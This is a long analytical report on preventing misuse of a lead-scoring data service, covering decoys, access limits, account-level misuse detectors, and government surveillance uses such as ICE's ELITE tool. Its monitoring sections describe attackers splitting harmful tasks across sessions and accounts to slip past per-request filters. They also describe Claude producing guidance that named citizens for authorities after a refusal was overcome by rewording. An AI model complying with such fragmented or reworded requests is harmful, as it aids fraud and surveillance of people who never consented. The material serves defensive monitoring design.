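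A scoring service could adapt the idea to combinations of data. Once a customer has added age to a list, the service could refuse to add income for the same people. It could also refuse a second average for nearly the same group, which would block the subtraction described above. These rules fail when two accounts each obtain one field and somebody joins the files outside the service. They also hinder honest customers who need both fields, such as a charity looking for older donors who could afford to leave it money.

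History-based rules can also restrain a provider's own staff. Epsilon's employees kept using a "psychic" client's data after a court stopped the scheme. Software could have locked that data on the day of the court order, as long as nobody in the sales unit could unlock it.

### Sending the message without handing over the list

A provider can withhold the ranked list from the customer and deliver the customer's message itself. Advertising platforms already do this. Facebook, for example, shows an ad to the people on a business's uploaded list without telling the business who matched or who clicked (The Tyee, *Facebook Flaw Zero In*, 2019). This protection relied on a minimum group size of 100, and The Tyee reported a security hole in it, so a service that withholds names still needs an effective minimum group size.

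Withholding the list is very effective against a security service searching for protesters, because the service needs names to question or arrest anyone. It also stops customers from reselling the list or joining it to other data.

Having the provider deliver messages without revealing recipients' names is less effective against fraud, because victims identify themselves when they reply. In the earlier example, the fraudster's message would still reach 100,000 people, and the 2,500 who paid would still give their names, but the fraudster could not sell the other 97,500 people's names or write to them again. The main advantage is that the provider can read every message before sending it. That helps only if someone acts on what the messages contain, and Meta, which delivers ads in this way, still ran many scam ads.

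This limit is hardest on honest customers. Sales staff can't hold a useful phone conversation with a customer whose name they don't know. The service could place calls through its own dialler and show staff one contact at a time, which would at least slow down anyone copying the list. It would also have to handle printing, postage and complaints, and charge for them.

### Decoy names

List owners have long planted decoys, which are false names whose mail goes to the owner, in the lists they rent out. ClickZ's *Direct Email Discipline*, an article from about 2000, describes the method for paper mailings. If a customer has paid to use the list once and a decoy receives two letters, the customer has broken the contract.

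US election law requires political committees to name their donors in public reports, but bars anyone from using those names to raise money or for commercial purposes. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) says that copying a donor list from these reports is illegal even with the committee's permission. According to an older FEC page, a committee may add up to ten fictitious names to each report to catch offenders.

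One such name was Kane E. Orsell, whom a Republican campaign committee invented for a donor list it filed in 1980. Orsell later received a mailing from the American Legislative Exchange Council. A federal court in Virginia traced how the name got there in *Fed. Elec. Com'n v. Amer. Intern. Demographic Serv* (1986). A code on the label identified the list as "Carriage Trade Conservatives". The Council's marketing company had ordered names from a list broker, which ordered that list from a company called Working Names. According to the FEC, Working Names had built four mailing lists from computer tapes of donor records. The wife of one of the defendants had bought two of those tapes, and she said she wanted to use them to remove outdated information from other lists. The false name revealed the misuse even though the data had passed through several companies before the letter was sent.

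A provider that gives each customer different decoys can tell which customer sent a letter to one of them. At 50 cents a letter for printing and postage, ten decoys cost an honest customer about $5. But a customer who mails only a random 5% of the list has just a 40% chance of writing to at least one of the ten. The decoys must also rank high enough to appear among the names the customer downloads.

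Decoys don't work in a list the customer uploads, because the customer knows which names it supplied. They also reveal nothing about a security service that never contacts the people on the list, and they detect fraud only after real people have received the same letter.

### Which limits block which misuse

The table ranks the limits separately for each kind of misuse, because a limit that is nearly useless against one can be the best protection against another.

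| Misuse | Most effective | Some help | Little or no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass prize fraud | Withholding the provider's added data | Sending messages for the customer after reading them; download limits; decoys | Minimum audience sizes; differential privacy |
| Searching for protesters | Withholding the ranked list | Purpose rules on added data | Decoys; differential privacy |
| Showing a message to one chosen person | A minimum size for the final audience | Fewer or broader targeting options | Withholding the list; differential privacy |
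| Working out one person's hidden data | Differential privacy with a shared budget | Refusing overlapping questions | A minimum group size alone |
| Reusing or reselling a rented list | Withholding the list | Decoys; download limits | Field removal; differential privacy |

Withholding the list blocks the widest range of misuse, but it is impractical for much of lead scoring. A provider that must offer downloads should start by withholding the data it adds from customers who haven't shown a need for it, then limit the size of new customers' downloads. Minimum group sizes and differential privacy are worth the effort mainly when the service reports on groups or lets customers target messages to them.

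A skilled fraudster can avoid most of these limits by uploading their own data and downloading an ordinary ranking, but the service then adds little to what they could do with free software.

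## Monitoring accounts for misuse over time

A customer can pass vetting, respect every limit on data and downloads, and still commit fraud through a series of ordinary steps. Account-level monitoring means judging all of a customer's activity over time rather than each request alone. Most published research on it concerns language models, where the problem is easier to see.

Suppose a user asks a language model for a login page on Monday, a password-reset email on Wednesday and help with web hosting on Friday. Web developers ask for all of these. The three requests together also cover most of what someone needs to steal passwords through a fake website, but a filter that checks one conversation at a time never compares them.

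OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text, changing code or creating a website, that could be innocent or part of an abuse. When OpenAI's models refused to write malicious software for a Russian-speaking developer, the developer asked for pieces of code that also have legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. The developer worked on the same code across many conversations and a few accounts, a pattern that no single conversation would have revealed.

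### How Magnet adds up evidence

Isak and Dressman (2026) found in *Magnet* that language models were on average more likely to help with a harmful task when the user split it across separate sessions. They built a detector for harmful tasks split this way.

In Magnet, experts first list the components that each kind of misuse needs. For phishing, the list might contain a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. A language model then reads what the AI system produced in each session and marks any listed components. It ignores the user's explanation, because anyone can claim to be a student working on a class project. The marks accumulate on the user's account across sessions, and Magnet flags the account once they cover a set fraction of any one list.

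In the invented example below, a provider that set the fraction at 60% would flag the account after the fourth session.

| Session | What the system produced | Components on the account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A form that captures passwords | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | A holiday itinerary | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | The same form in another colour | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | A password-reset email | 2 of 3 |

Suspicion does not rise when the user repeats a component or fall after a harmless session. A detector that averaged suspicion over all sessions would rate this user as less suspicious after each harmless session, such as one spent planning a holiday.

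Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One detector judged each session separately. The other picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

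F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A detector with 100% precision and 10% recall has an ordinary average of 55% but an F1 of only 18%. Magnet's precision in the table is calculated from its F1 and recall.

Most of the improvement came simply from looking across sessions. If half of the scenarios were malicious, Magnet caught 126 of 168 and the 20-message method caught 121, a gap that could be due to chance. But when the researchers padded a user's history with up to 25 copies of one session, Magnet's recall stayed between 62% and 73%, while the 20-message method's fell from 59% to 43%.

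The results cover only two kinds of harm, phishing and making petrol bombs. Isak and Dressman also assumed that each attacker uses one account and doesn't adapt to the detector. Magnet can find only misuse whose components an expert has already listed, so its recall on these familiar attacks is a poor guide to how well it would detect new ones.

### Why most flags would be wrong

The 95% precision, which seems good enough to act on, depends on how common misuse is among the accounts checked. If half of the 336 scenarios were malicious, Magnet wrongly flagged about 6 of the 168 benign ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.57%.

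The fictional lead-scoring service has 20 malicious customers and 19,980 honest ones. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, Magnet would catch 15 of the malicious customers and flag about 713 of the honest ones. Only 15 of the 728 flags, or about 2%, would be right. The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate, is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

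| Share of customers who are malicious | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Even in the last row, a flagged customer is about 21 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. That makes the flags useful for deciding whom to check, but they are far too weak to justify closing accounts.

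The service could easily reduce the false alarms in the third row by monitoring only the 2,000 customers who want the added data. If all 20 malicious customers are among them, as in the tiered-access example, the service would still catch 15 malicious customers but flag only about 71 honest ones.

The estimate of 713 is rough because it rests on about six errors. With so few, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 1.3% to 7.6%, which would mean flagging between about 260 and 1,500 honest customers. The harmless scenarios were also a mixture of ordinary chatbot conversations and failed attacks, and neither closely resembles a marketing department's work.

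False-alarm rates are also hard to compare when some are measured per session and others per customer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a detector that reads a language model's internal activity. The detector flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. At that rate, an honest customer with 50 sessions a year would have about a 24% chance of at least one false flag, if errors were independent. An assessor should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate per customer over a stated period.

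### What a second review has to achieve

Reviewers have to check the 728 flagged accounts before the provider acts on them. Suppose they confirm 12 of the 15 malicious customers and wrongly clear the other three. The table shows how many honest customers they would have to clear for the remaining flags to be reliable.

| Share of final flags that are right | Honest customers still flagged | Honest customers the review must clear |
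|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 98.3% |
| 80% | 3 | 99.6% |
| 92% | 1 | 99.9% |

The labour is affordable. At half an hour each and $40 an hour, 728 reviews cost $14,560, compared with $640,000 for vetting every customer in advance. Finding enough evidence is harder. A reviewer who sees only the detector's numbers will struggle to tell a charity from a fraudster, so reviewers need information the detector lacked, such as the customer's letters.

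*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage system Uber uses to monitor its employees' AI agents for attacks and data leaks. A language model quickly screens each session and passes anything doubtful to a slower model, which can look up source code, known attack methods and company policy. On a benchmark of 302 tasks, the system caught 67% of attacks with no false alarms. Without access to source code, it caught only 57%.

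The benchmark made the system look more precise than it was in real use. Uber's human reviewers judged 34% of its alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false. The other 17% were accurate but not malicious, and came mainly from people Uber had employed to test its security. A scoring service should expect worse figures, because the most frequent real problem at Uber was exposed passwords and keys, which are fairly common.

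Screening also misses some real cases. When Li and colleagues sent every benchmark task straight to the slower model, the system caught 80% of the attacks, with two false alarms and 29% higher costs. At the example service, a review that confirms 12 of 15 malicious customers reduces overall recall from 75% to 60%.

Wrongful closures harm the people who lose their accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's software has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that owners can often appeal only to more AI. If the example service closed 2% of the 713 honest accounts, about 14 businesses would lose a tool they use to find customers. The service could hold a flagged customer's large exports while it asks for an explanation, and have a person decide any appeal.

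### A component list for target selection

To use Magnet's method, a scoring service would need a list of components for target selection. For prize fraud, the list might look like this.

| Component | Honest customers who also have it |
|---|---|
| A list scored by likelihood of replying | Nearly all of them |
| Age or income added to the list | Retirement homes, charities seeking bequests |
| A label that records payments after earlier letters | Charities, mail-order companies |
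| An export of the highest scorers | Nearly all of them |
| A letter that promises a prize for a fee | Almost none |

Only the letter is rare in legitimate work, and the service never receives it if the customer prints and mails it elsewhere. A list for finding protesters is similarly hard to identify. Its most distinctive component is a label recording who attended a demonstration, but trade unions, campaign groups and political parties keep the same information about their supporters.

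Phishing is easier to detect because some of its components have few honest uses. Outside security training, honest users rarely build a page that imitates another organisation's login and saves the passwords people type. Suppose 60% of malicious users and 0.5% of honest ones build such a page. In a population like the example service's, flagging this component would catch 12 malicious users and about 100 honest ones, so about 11% of flags would be correct. Now suppose 95% of malicious users and 70% of honest ones export their highest scorers. Flagging these exports would catch 19 malicious users and almost 14,000 honest ones, so about 0.14% of flags would be correct, compared with 0.1% if users were picked at random.

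Adding more common components to the list doesn't solve this, since a busy charity may have nearly all of them. In Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts, the kind of technique an account used was a better indicator of its risk than the number of techniques. The 54 accounts that used AI to move through a network after breaking in had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Part of that gap may come from the scoring itself, which treats such techniques as especially risky. The study also included no honest accounts, so it can't show how well any technique separates honest users from malicious ones.

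When the components are ordinary, permanent marks also make honest customers more likely to be flagged the longer they use the service. Suppose a list has five components, three are enough for a flag, and an honest customer has a 5% chance each month of producing any given one. About 0.1% of honest customers would have three marks after one month, 42% after a year and 85% after two years. If marks expired after three months, the figure would level off at about 2%, but a patient fraudster could spread the work over a longer period.

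A scoring service should therefore give most weight to rare components and count common ones only when they concern the same list of people. It can also flag activity that contradicts the purpose the customer declared during vetting. For example, it would be strange for a furniture shop to label people for attending demonstrations, though not for a trade union. Some contradictions will be innocent, since businesses change what they sell, but they still give the reviewer something specific to ask about.

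### Where Anthropic's safeguards held and failed

Safeguards that judge each request on its own can miss a lot of misuse, as experience with Claude shows. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes two units linked to Iran's security forces. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests to build surveillance software. The software included a browser extension, disguised as a tool for prayer times, that collected the identities of social media users.

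Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user. The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks over later sessions.

Rewording a request could also overcome a refusal. Claude declined to prepare a weekly report for a Chinese operation against unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. In a related case, it complied across many sessions without intervention.

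The procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau avoided suspicion without clever wording because their price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches seemed "individually mundane", according to Anthropic. But the manager had also used Claude to write briefings for a director that openly described how to evade European trade controls. Reading the whole account therefore revealed a purpose that was not apparent from the routine requests alone.

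This is good evidence for account-level monitoring of language models, but weaker evidence for monitoring scoring services, whose customers upload tables and have no reason to describe their plans. The report also covers only misuse that Anthropic eventually found, so readers can't use it to calculate what share the safeguards or the investigators missed.

### Misuse spread over several accounts

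An attacker can defeat account-level monitoring by opening more accounts. Anthropic found that one person in Bangladesh had rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. A group of Russian freelancers developing armed drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary work, so even a thorough reviewer would have found nothing wrong in those eight.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) likewise assumes that a provider can track each user under a stable identifier, but acknowledges that attackers may switch accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by details harder to change, such as payment methods and devices. A scoring service that vets its customers can also use the owner's verified identity and bank account. However, honest businesses can share an office or a marketing agency, so a link should lead to a joint review of the accounts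 and never count as proof.

Another method looks for similar activity in accounts that have no known connection. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary monitor to score how suspicious each request is. Software then groups requests with similar content across accounts. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

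The researchers hid cyberattacks in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and interrupted 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% and interrupted 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% of attacks, the ordinary one caught 55%, and both interrupted about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

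Brown and colleagues conclude that the method helps but doesn't solve the problem, and its advantage shrinks as honest traffic grows. The example service has 999 honest customers for every malicious one, ten times the ratio in the harder test. Its honest customers also closely resemble one another. Two accounts that upload the same 10,000 names might belong to one fraudster or to two charities that rented the same mailing list.

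### Complaints, bank reports and tips

The evidence that distinguishes a charity from a fraudster usually appears after the user has exported the list. People who receive a fraudulent letter may complain, and their banks may notice payments to an unfamiliar company. A scoring service can collect some of this evidence through a public complaints form, regular searches of court records, and an agreement with banks about which customers to report. It can also include decoy names in the data it supplies so that it receives copies of the letters.

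Suppose 12 of the 15 malicious customers that the detector flagged have drawn several complaints, compared with 2% of the 713 honest customers it flagged. Keeping only the flags on customers with several complaints would leave 12 malicious customers and about 14 honest ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be right. A simple count of complaints would then come close to the lowest standard set for the second review. The improvement might be smaller in practice, because an honest charity that writes to many older people may attract both flags and complaints.

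The service can use a complaint only if it knows which customer sent the letter. Recipients know the name on the letter and banks know the account that received the money, but neither knows which company scored the list. The service therefore needs to record its customers' trading names and bank details during vetting so it can match them to outside reports.

Abdullahi (2026), in *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*, reports that the EU called for easier reporting and better verification of advertisers in its preliminary findings against Meta. Easier reporting helps most with fraud that victims recognise, because people who still believe a scam is real won't report it, though their bank or family might.

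Other companies can supply evidence too. Anthropic discovered the Kenyan operation that mass-produced political posts after OpenAI passed on a tip about banned users who had returned to its service. In a separate case, OpenAI banned a group of accounts linked to phishing. At least one was registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages.

Journalism may be the best outside signal of surveillance, because people on a secret watch list don't know to complain. The journalism network Forbidden Stories published an investigation of S2T's surveillance products in February 2023, more than three years before Anthropic banned an account linked to that company. A search for the company's name would have turned up the investigation, if the account holder had given the right name.

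Outside reports can also be false or malicious. One of the Iranian units used Claude to build a program that mass-reports Telegram accounts, and a Chinese operation planned coordinated reporting against Uyghur journalists. A rival business could do the same to a scoring service's customer. Complaints should prompt a review, and ten identical complaints from new email addresses should count for much less than ten from people who can each show a letter.

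Most of these signals arrive after somebody has been harmed, but they can still limit the damage when a fraudster targets the same people repeatedly. One of Epsilon's clients did this, so a provider that acted on early complaints could have prevented many of the later losses.

### The privacy cost of keeping records

Monitoring over time requires a provider to keep records it might otherwise delete. If each of the example service's 20,000 customers uploads 5,000 contacts, keeping every upload means storing 100 million records to find 20 malicious customers. Most of the people in those records have never heard of the service. A thief who copied the records would get lists of people likely to answer a letter.

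The service could store much less by keeping only a record of each customer's field names, label description, list sizes and exports. This would support many of the checks described above without storing anyone's name. Magnet's marks are even more compact, with only a one or a zero per component for each account.

But if the service keeps only the marks, neither a reviewer nor a customer who wants to appeal can check whether a mark was correct. The service also can't search past sessions for a component that an expert adds later. A reasonable compromise is to keep the marks for longer than the underlying material, which the service could delete after a few months, or later for accounts under review.

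Uber keeps its monitoring data for 13 months. According to Li and colleagues, only security staff can see it, and software removes passwords and other secrets where possible. A scoring service should restrict access similarly, because its sales staff could misuse a file showing which customers have the most responsive lists.

Some honest customers have good reasons to want no records kept. For example, a human rights group may score its supporters to plan a campaign, and a government could later demand the list from the service. But an exemption for such customers would also attract people with something to hide. Anthropic found that the life-science platform that evaded its bans also hid the content of its traffic by sending it through a service with zero data retention, which stores no conversations. It concluded that safe access to advanced biology requires at least basic data retention,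 along with checks on accounts and institutions.

That conclusion is harder to apply to a scoring service, where misuse is less catastrophic and the records describe people who never agreed to the monitoring. The service could give a vetted human rights group an account that retains no records if the group uploads its own data and doesn't use the age and income fields.

### Tools on customers' own machines

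A provider can't monitor software that runs on somebody else's computer. A consultant for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local equipment with local AI models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account stopped further engineering help but had no effect on the platform. A weapons group in Yemen had similarly built an offline simulation toolkit by the time Anthropic banned the group's accounts.

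A provider has the same blind spot when it sells scoring software that customers install themselves. The provider could require the software to send back usage reports, but a customer with bad intentions can disconnect it from the internet. Making the software work only with a connection would stop this, but the provider would lose honest customers such as hospitals that may not let patient data leave their own network.

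A better approach is to keep the purchased data on the provider's servers. In the earlier estimates, this data was worth about ten times as much to a skilled fraudster as the provider's model. If customers run the model themselves but have to request age and income data for each list, the provider can still monitor those requests. The provider couldn't monitor customers who need only the model after they install it, so it has to do most of its checking before the sale.

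## Government customers and disputed uses

Vetting and monitoring work best against customers who hide what they are doing. A government agency may state its purpose openly and have legal authority for it, while critics call the use an abuse. Checking the agency's identity and record does not resolve that dispute, because nobody doubts who it is. The assessor has to judge the use itself, often before any court has ruled on it.

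### How ELITE finds people

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, supplies a tool called ELITE to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, an article from January 2026, draws on a leaked user guide, procurement records and an ICE officer's testimony to describe the tool. According to the guide, ELITE is for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets".

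An officer opens a map of people whom ICE may want to detain and filters it by criteria such as location or criminal record. The officer then selects people one by one or draws a shape around an area. For each person, ELITE shows a name, photograph, date of birth, immigration number and address, along with the source of the address and a confidence score out of 100. The score depends on the source and on how recent the address is. The guide's two examples are 98.95 and 77.25. Officers can also look up to 50 people by name at once.

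The score works like a lead score for addresses. It shows staff where a visit is likely to succeed, not how dangerous someone is. The ICE officer described it as a probability. If that is right, about 11 of every 50 addresses rated 77.25 would be wrong, and somebody else may answer the door.

Palantir and the officer describe the tool's use differently. Palantir (2026) wrote to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, that ELITE finds likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and is "not for mass prioritization" of places where many such people might live. The officer was testifying about an October 2025 raid in Woodburn, Oregon, where lawyers say the authorities arrested more than 30 people. According to this testimony, officers would choose a denser area over a house with one pin and a 10% chance of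 finding the person. Officers had also checked licence plates around Woodburn, so ELITE was probably not their only reason for going there.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because a map of specific people's likely addresses also shows which neighbourhoods have many of them. Suppose one house has a single person on the map, with a 90% chance that the address is right, and an apartment complex has 20 people at 40% each. A team would expect to find 0.9 people at the house and 8 at the complex. Agents in Woodburn had a goal of eight arrests per team per day, according to local reporting cited by 404 Media. A team with that goal would go to the complex, where it would also knock on about 12 doors where the person it wanted didn't live.

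An assessor should treat searching an area by drawing a shape on the map as a separate feature with its own misuse case. It uses the same records and scores as searching for a named person, but it lets officers start with a place and then find reasons to go there. EFF adds that the guide includes instructions for operators to turn off filters to show everyone in a "Special Operations" dataset, a group that ICE's leadership has chosen for action.

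### How the agency classified the tool

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, lists its uses of AI in a public inventory. Under a Trump administration memo, an AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Law enforcement uses are presumed to be high-impact, but officials can decide that a particular use is not.

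According to the ELITE entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, language models extract addresses from criminal records such as warrants, and officers review the addresses before deciding what to do. By this account, the AI cleans up data, and the enforcement decision is based on a full investigation by people. The entry doesn't mention ELITE's map or confidence scores.

The reasoning is sound for the component that copies addresses out of warrants, because that component doesn't decide whom to arrest. But the officer testified about the whole tool, and the testimony suggests that the map can influence where a team goes. Human review after that point can stop an unlawful arrest without changing which neighbourhood the team visits.

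The classification determines which safeguards apply. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), high-impact uses need testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training and an appeal process. Uses that officials have exempted don't have to meet the same standards. In January 2026, DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as exempt in the way ELITE is, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

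ICE treated another scoring tool more strictly. Its "Hurricane Score" rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. ICE labelled it high-impact and had retired it by July 2026. A score attached to an address is harder to recognise as a judgement about a person than one attached to the person directly, because it looks like clerical information even when it helps determine who gets a visit.

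### Choosing drivers by their finances

Border Patrol, part of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), has units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (September 2026) revealed that these teams analyse people's financial activity and pass names to local police. The police then stop drivers who aren't suspected of any particular crime.

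The Montana Highway Patrol stopped a driver, Kyle Olson, in May. The official reason was an obstructed licence plate. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports that, before the stop, a Border Patrol analyst had found "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", reviewed Olson's criminal history and alerted a highway patrol sergeant. Officers charged Olson with driving under the influence, and the authorities later charged him with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

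Olson learned of the analyst's role only because he faced charges. Prosecutors had to give his defence a DHS document describing it, which he shared with 404 Media, as Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026) reports. Drivers whom police stop, search and release have no criminal case, so they receive no such document. The stops that become public are therefore likely to be those where officers found something, which makes published successes a poor guide to how often the method works.

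The hidden part could be large. Suppose 100 of 100,000 drivers are carrying drugs to sell, and a financial pattern flags 60% of them and 3% of everyone else. It flags 60 traffickers and 2,997 other people, so about 2% of flagged drivers are traffickers. The lift is nearly 20, higher than for most of the sales models described earlier, but if police stopped every flagged driver, they would stop about 50 innocent people for each trafficker.

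CBP declined to say what financial activity it monitors, where the data comes from or whether it obtains warrants. It defended the work to 404 Media as a sensible way to find criminals. Its teams in the Spokane and Laredo sectors looked for "indicators of potential smuggling and criminal activity", according to a Military.com report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns*. CBP has 20 sectors and would not say whether others have such teams.

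The practice may well be legal. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people have a reduced expectation of privacy in records held by their banks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that CBP's silence about how it acquired the records raises concerns that it is violating people's privacy and statutory rights. Neither an outsider nor a company that CBP asked to improve the model could tell whether the practice is legal without knowing the source of the data.

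Critics also object to hiding the real reason for a stop, a practice called parallel construction. Border Patrol has done something similar with stops based on driving routes. PBS describes a Texas driver whom a local officer stopped for going 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. According to police and court records, Border Patrol had requested the stop. Appealing the ticket doesn't solve the problem, because a driver who wins still doesn't learn what pattern led to the stop and may match it again the next week.

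### Location data from advertising

A company can supply data for government surveillance without having a government customer. Many apps sell advertising space through real-time bidding, an auction that takes place while the page or app loads. The app sends potential advertisers details about the user, which can include the phone's location and advertising ID. The recipients can keep and resell these details.

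CBP has bought online advertising data to follow phones over time. *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal DHS document about the purchases and explains that such data often comes from ordinary apps such as games, dating services and fitness trackers. According to Gizmodo's *Feds Used Online Advertising Data to Track the Public’s Phone Locations*, the document concerns a pilot that ran from 2019 to 2021, so it doesn't show what CBP does now.

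In 2025, ICE bought Webloc, a tool that holds the locations of millions of phones and lets users search for phones that were in a chosen area during a given period. EFF (2026) reports that ICE, CBP and the FBI have also bought location data from a broker and used it to identify immigrants whom officers later arrested. In March 2026, about 70 members of Congress asked the DHS oversight body to investigate ICE's purchases.

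An advertising ID is a random number, but a phone that spends every night at one house is easy to link to the people who live there. Minimum audience sizes and rules about targeting options don't prevent this, because bidders receive the data during the auction, before any ad appears. A provider would have to send bidders less information, such as a city instead of coordinates. That would cost some honest advertisers money, particularly a café that wants to reach people within walking distance.

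In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for location records held by phone companies, in a case about 127 days of one person's movements. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reports that the FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still buys location data from other companies. Police may therefore need a judge's approval to get someone's movements from a phone company but be able to buy similar information from a broker without it.

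Intelligence agencies have begun to disclose more about such purchases. Their coordinating office published its first report on commercial data in September 2026, with figures on how much sensitive data the agencies buy. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require the same disclosure from federal law enforcement.

### Whose standard should apply

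One view is that the law should settle disputes over how governments use software. Voters choose a government, legislators write the rules and judges enforce them, while a software company has no public mandate and sees only part of the facts. This argument is persuasive when the law is clear and enforceable. It is weaker for Border Patrol's financial analysis, because a judge can't rule on a method that nobody mentions in court.

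A clear court ruling may not protect people if the agency doesn't follow it. In December 2025, federal judge Vince Chhabria ruled that health officials could give ICE certain details, such as home addresses, about immigrants without lawful status enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The ruling covered the states that had sued. In January, the officials sent ICE far more than the order allowed, including a file on millions of people, some of them in the country legally. ICE passed improperly shared data to Palantir, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*.

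ICE was supposed to delete the data. Officials later accidentally sent it the file again, and a search found that half a dozen ICE users still had copies of the January version. Palantir said it had purged the data on the government's instructions. NPR doesn't report that anyone loaded the file into ELITE, so this is evidence about data handling, not about particular arrests. But it shows that a supplier could check the legal basis in December, find it satisfactory, and still hold unlawfully shared records a few weeks later.

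EFF wants companies to apply human-rights standards, which can forbid what the law permits. Palantir has endorsed the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, and it calls its legal duties "the floor" for assessing risk. EFF and Palantir disagree about what those commitments require. EFF asked what Palantir had investigated before taking the work, what reports of misuse it had received and what it had changed as a result. Palantir described its procedures and said confidentiality limited what it could disclose, but it gave no examples of these.

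Palantir's best argument is that staying involved can reduce harm. It says ELITE shows officers whether a person has a legal status or a court order that prevents removal. An officer with this information might avoid an unlawful arrest that an officer with an old address list would make. EFF replies that human rights are a matter of outcomes, and that nearly one in five ICE arrests were street arrests of Latino people with no criminal history or removal order. That figure covers ICE as a whole, so it doesn't show what ELITE contributed. Neither side compares the rates of mistaken arrests with and without the tool, which would help most.

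Amnesty International, according to the ACLU, says that Palantir's human-rights responsibilities require it to "immediately cease" its work with the deportation programme. EPIC wants lawmakers to rein in predictive policing by federal agencies. A legal ban has an advantage over one company's withdrawal because it binds every supplier, so the agency can't turn to a competitor. But the ban's definition may leave out similar tools. A ban on scores that predict a person's behaviour, for example, would have covered the Hurricane Score but probably not ELITE, which rates addresses.

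The opposite objection is that private companies shouldn't set public policy. Palantir wrote that it supports democratic institutions and does not make that support conditional "on political orientation". A company that served only governments whose politics it shared would be hard to defend, particularly if no one else could supply the product. But an agency can usually buy ordinary scoring software from someone else, so one company's refusal wouldn't prevent the agency from using it.

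Companies also influence policy when they agree to supply a tool. Whoever added the map-drawing feature to ELITE made it easier to search a neighbourhood, whether or not any official had decided that ICE should work that way. A provider can respect an elected government's right to enforce the law and still decide which features to build, provided it applies the same published rules to every government.

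### Terms for a government customer

Suppose an immigration agency asks the fictional lead-scoring service to rank 10,000 people with final removal orders by how likely each person's recorded address is to be current. The agency would pass ordinary vetting within minutes. Instead of relying on that vetting, the service could make the sale conditional on five terms.

| Term | What the service could ask for |
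|---|---|
| Written purpose | Ranking the addresses of named people with final removal orders, with no searches by area |
| Legal basis | The law or agreement that permits the use of each data source, checked again after any court ruling |
| Appeal | A way for people to correct their records, and disclosure of the score in any court case that follows |
| Audit rights | A recorded reason for every search, and an outside review of a random sample |
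| Withdrawal | A list of events that allow the service to suspend a feature or end the contract |

The written purpose should name the population, the predicted outcome and the action that follows. A purpose such as "supporting enforcement" would cover almost any use. Software can enforce part of a precise purpose, for instance by requiring a case number for each search. An agency could still look people up in batches of 50 and plot the addresses on its own map, but covering all 10,000 people would take 200 searches, each recorded in the log.

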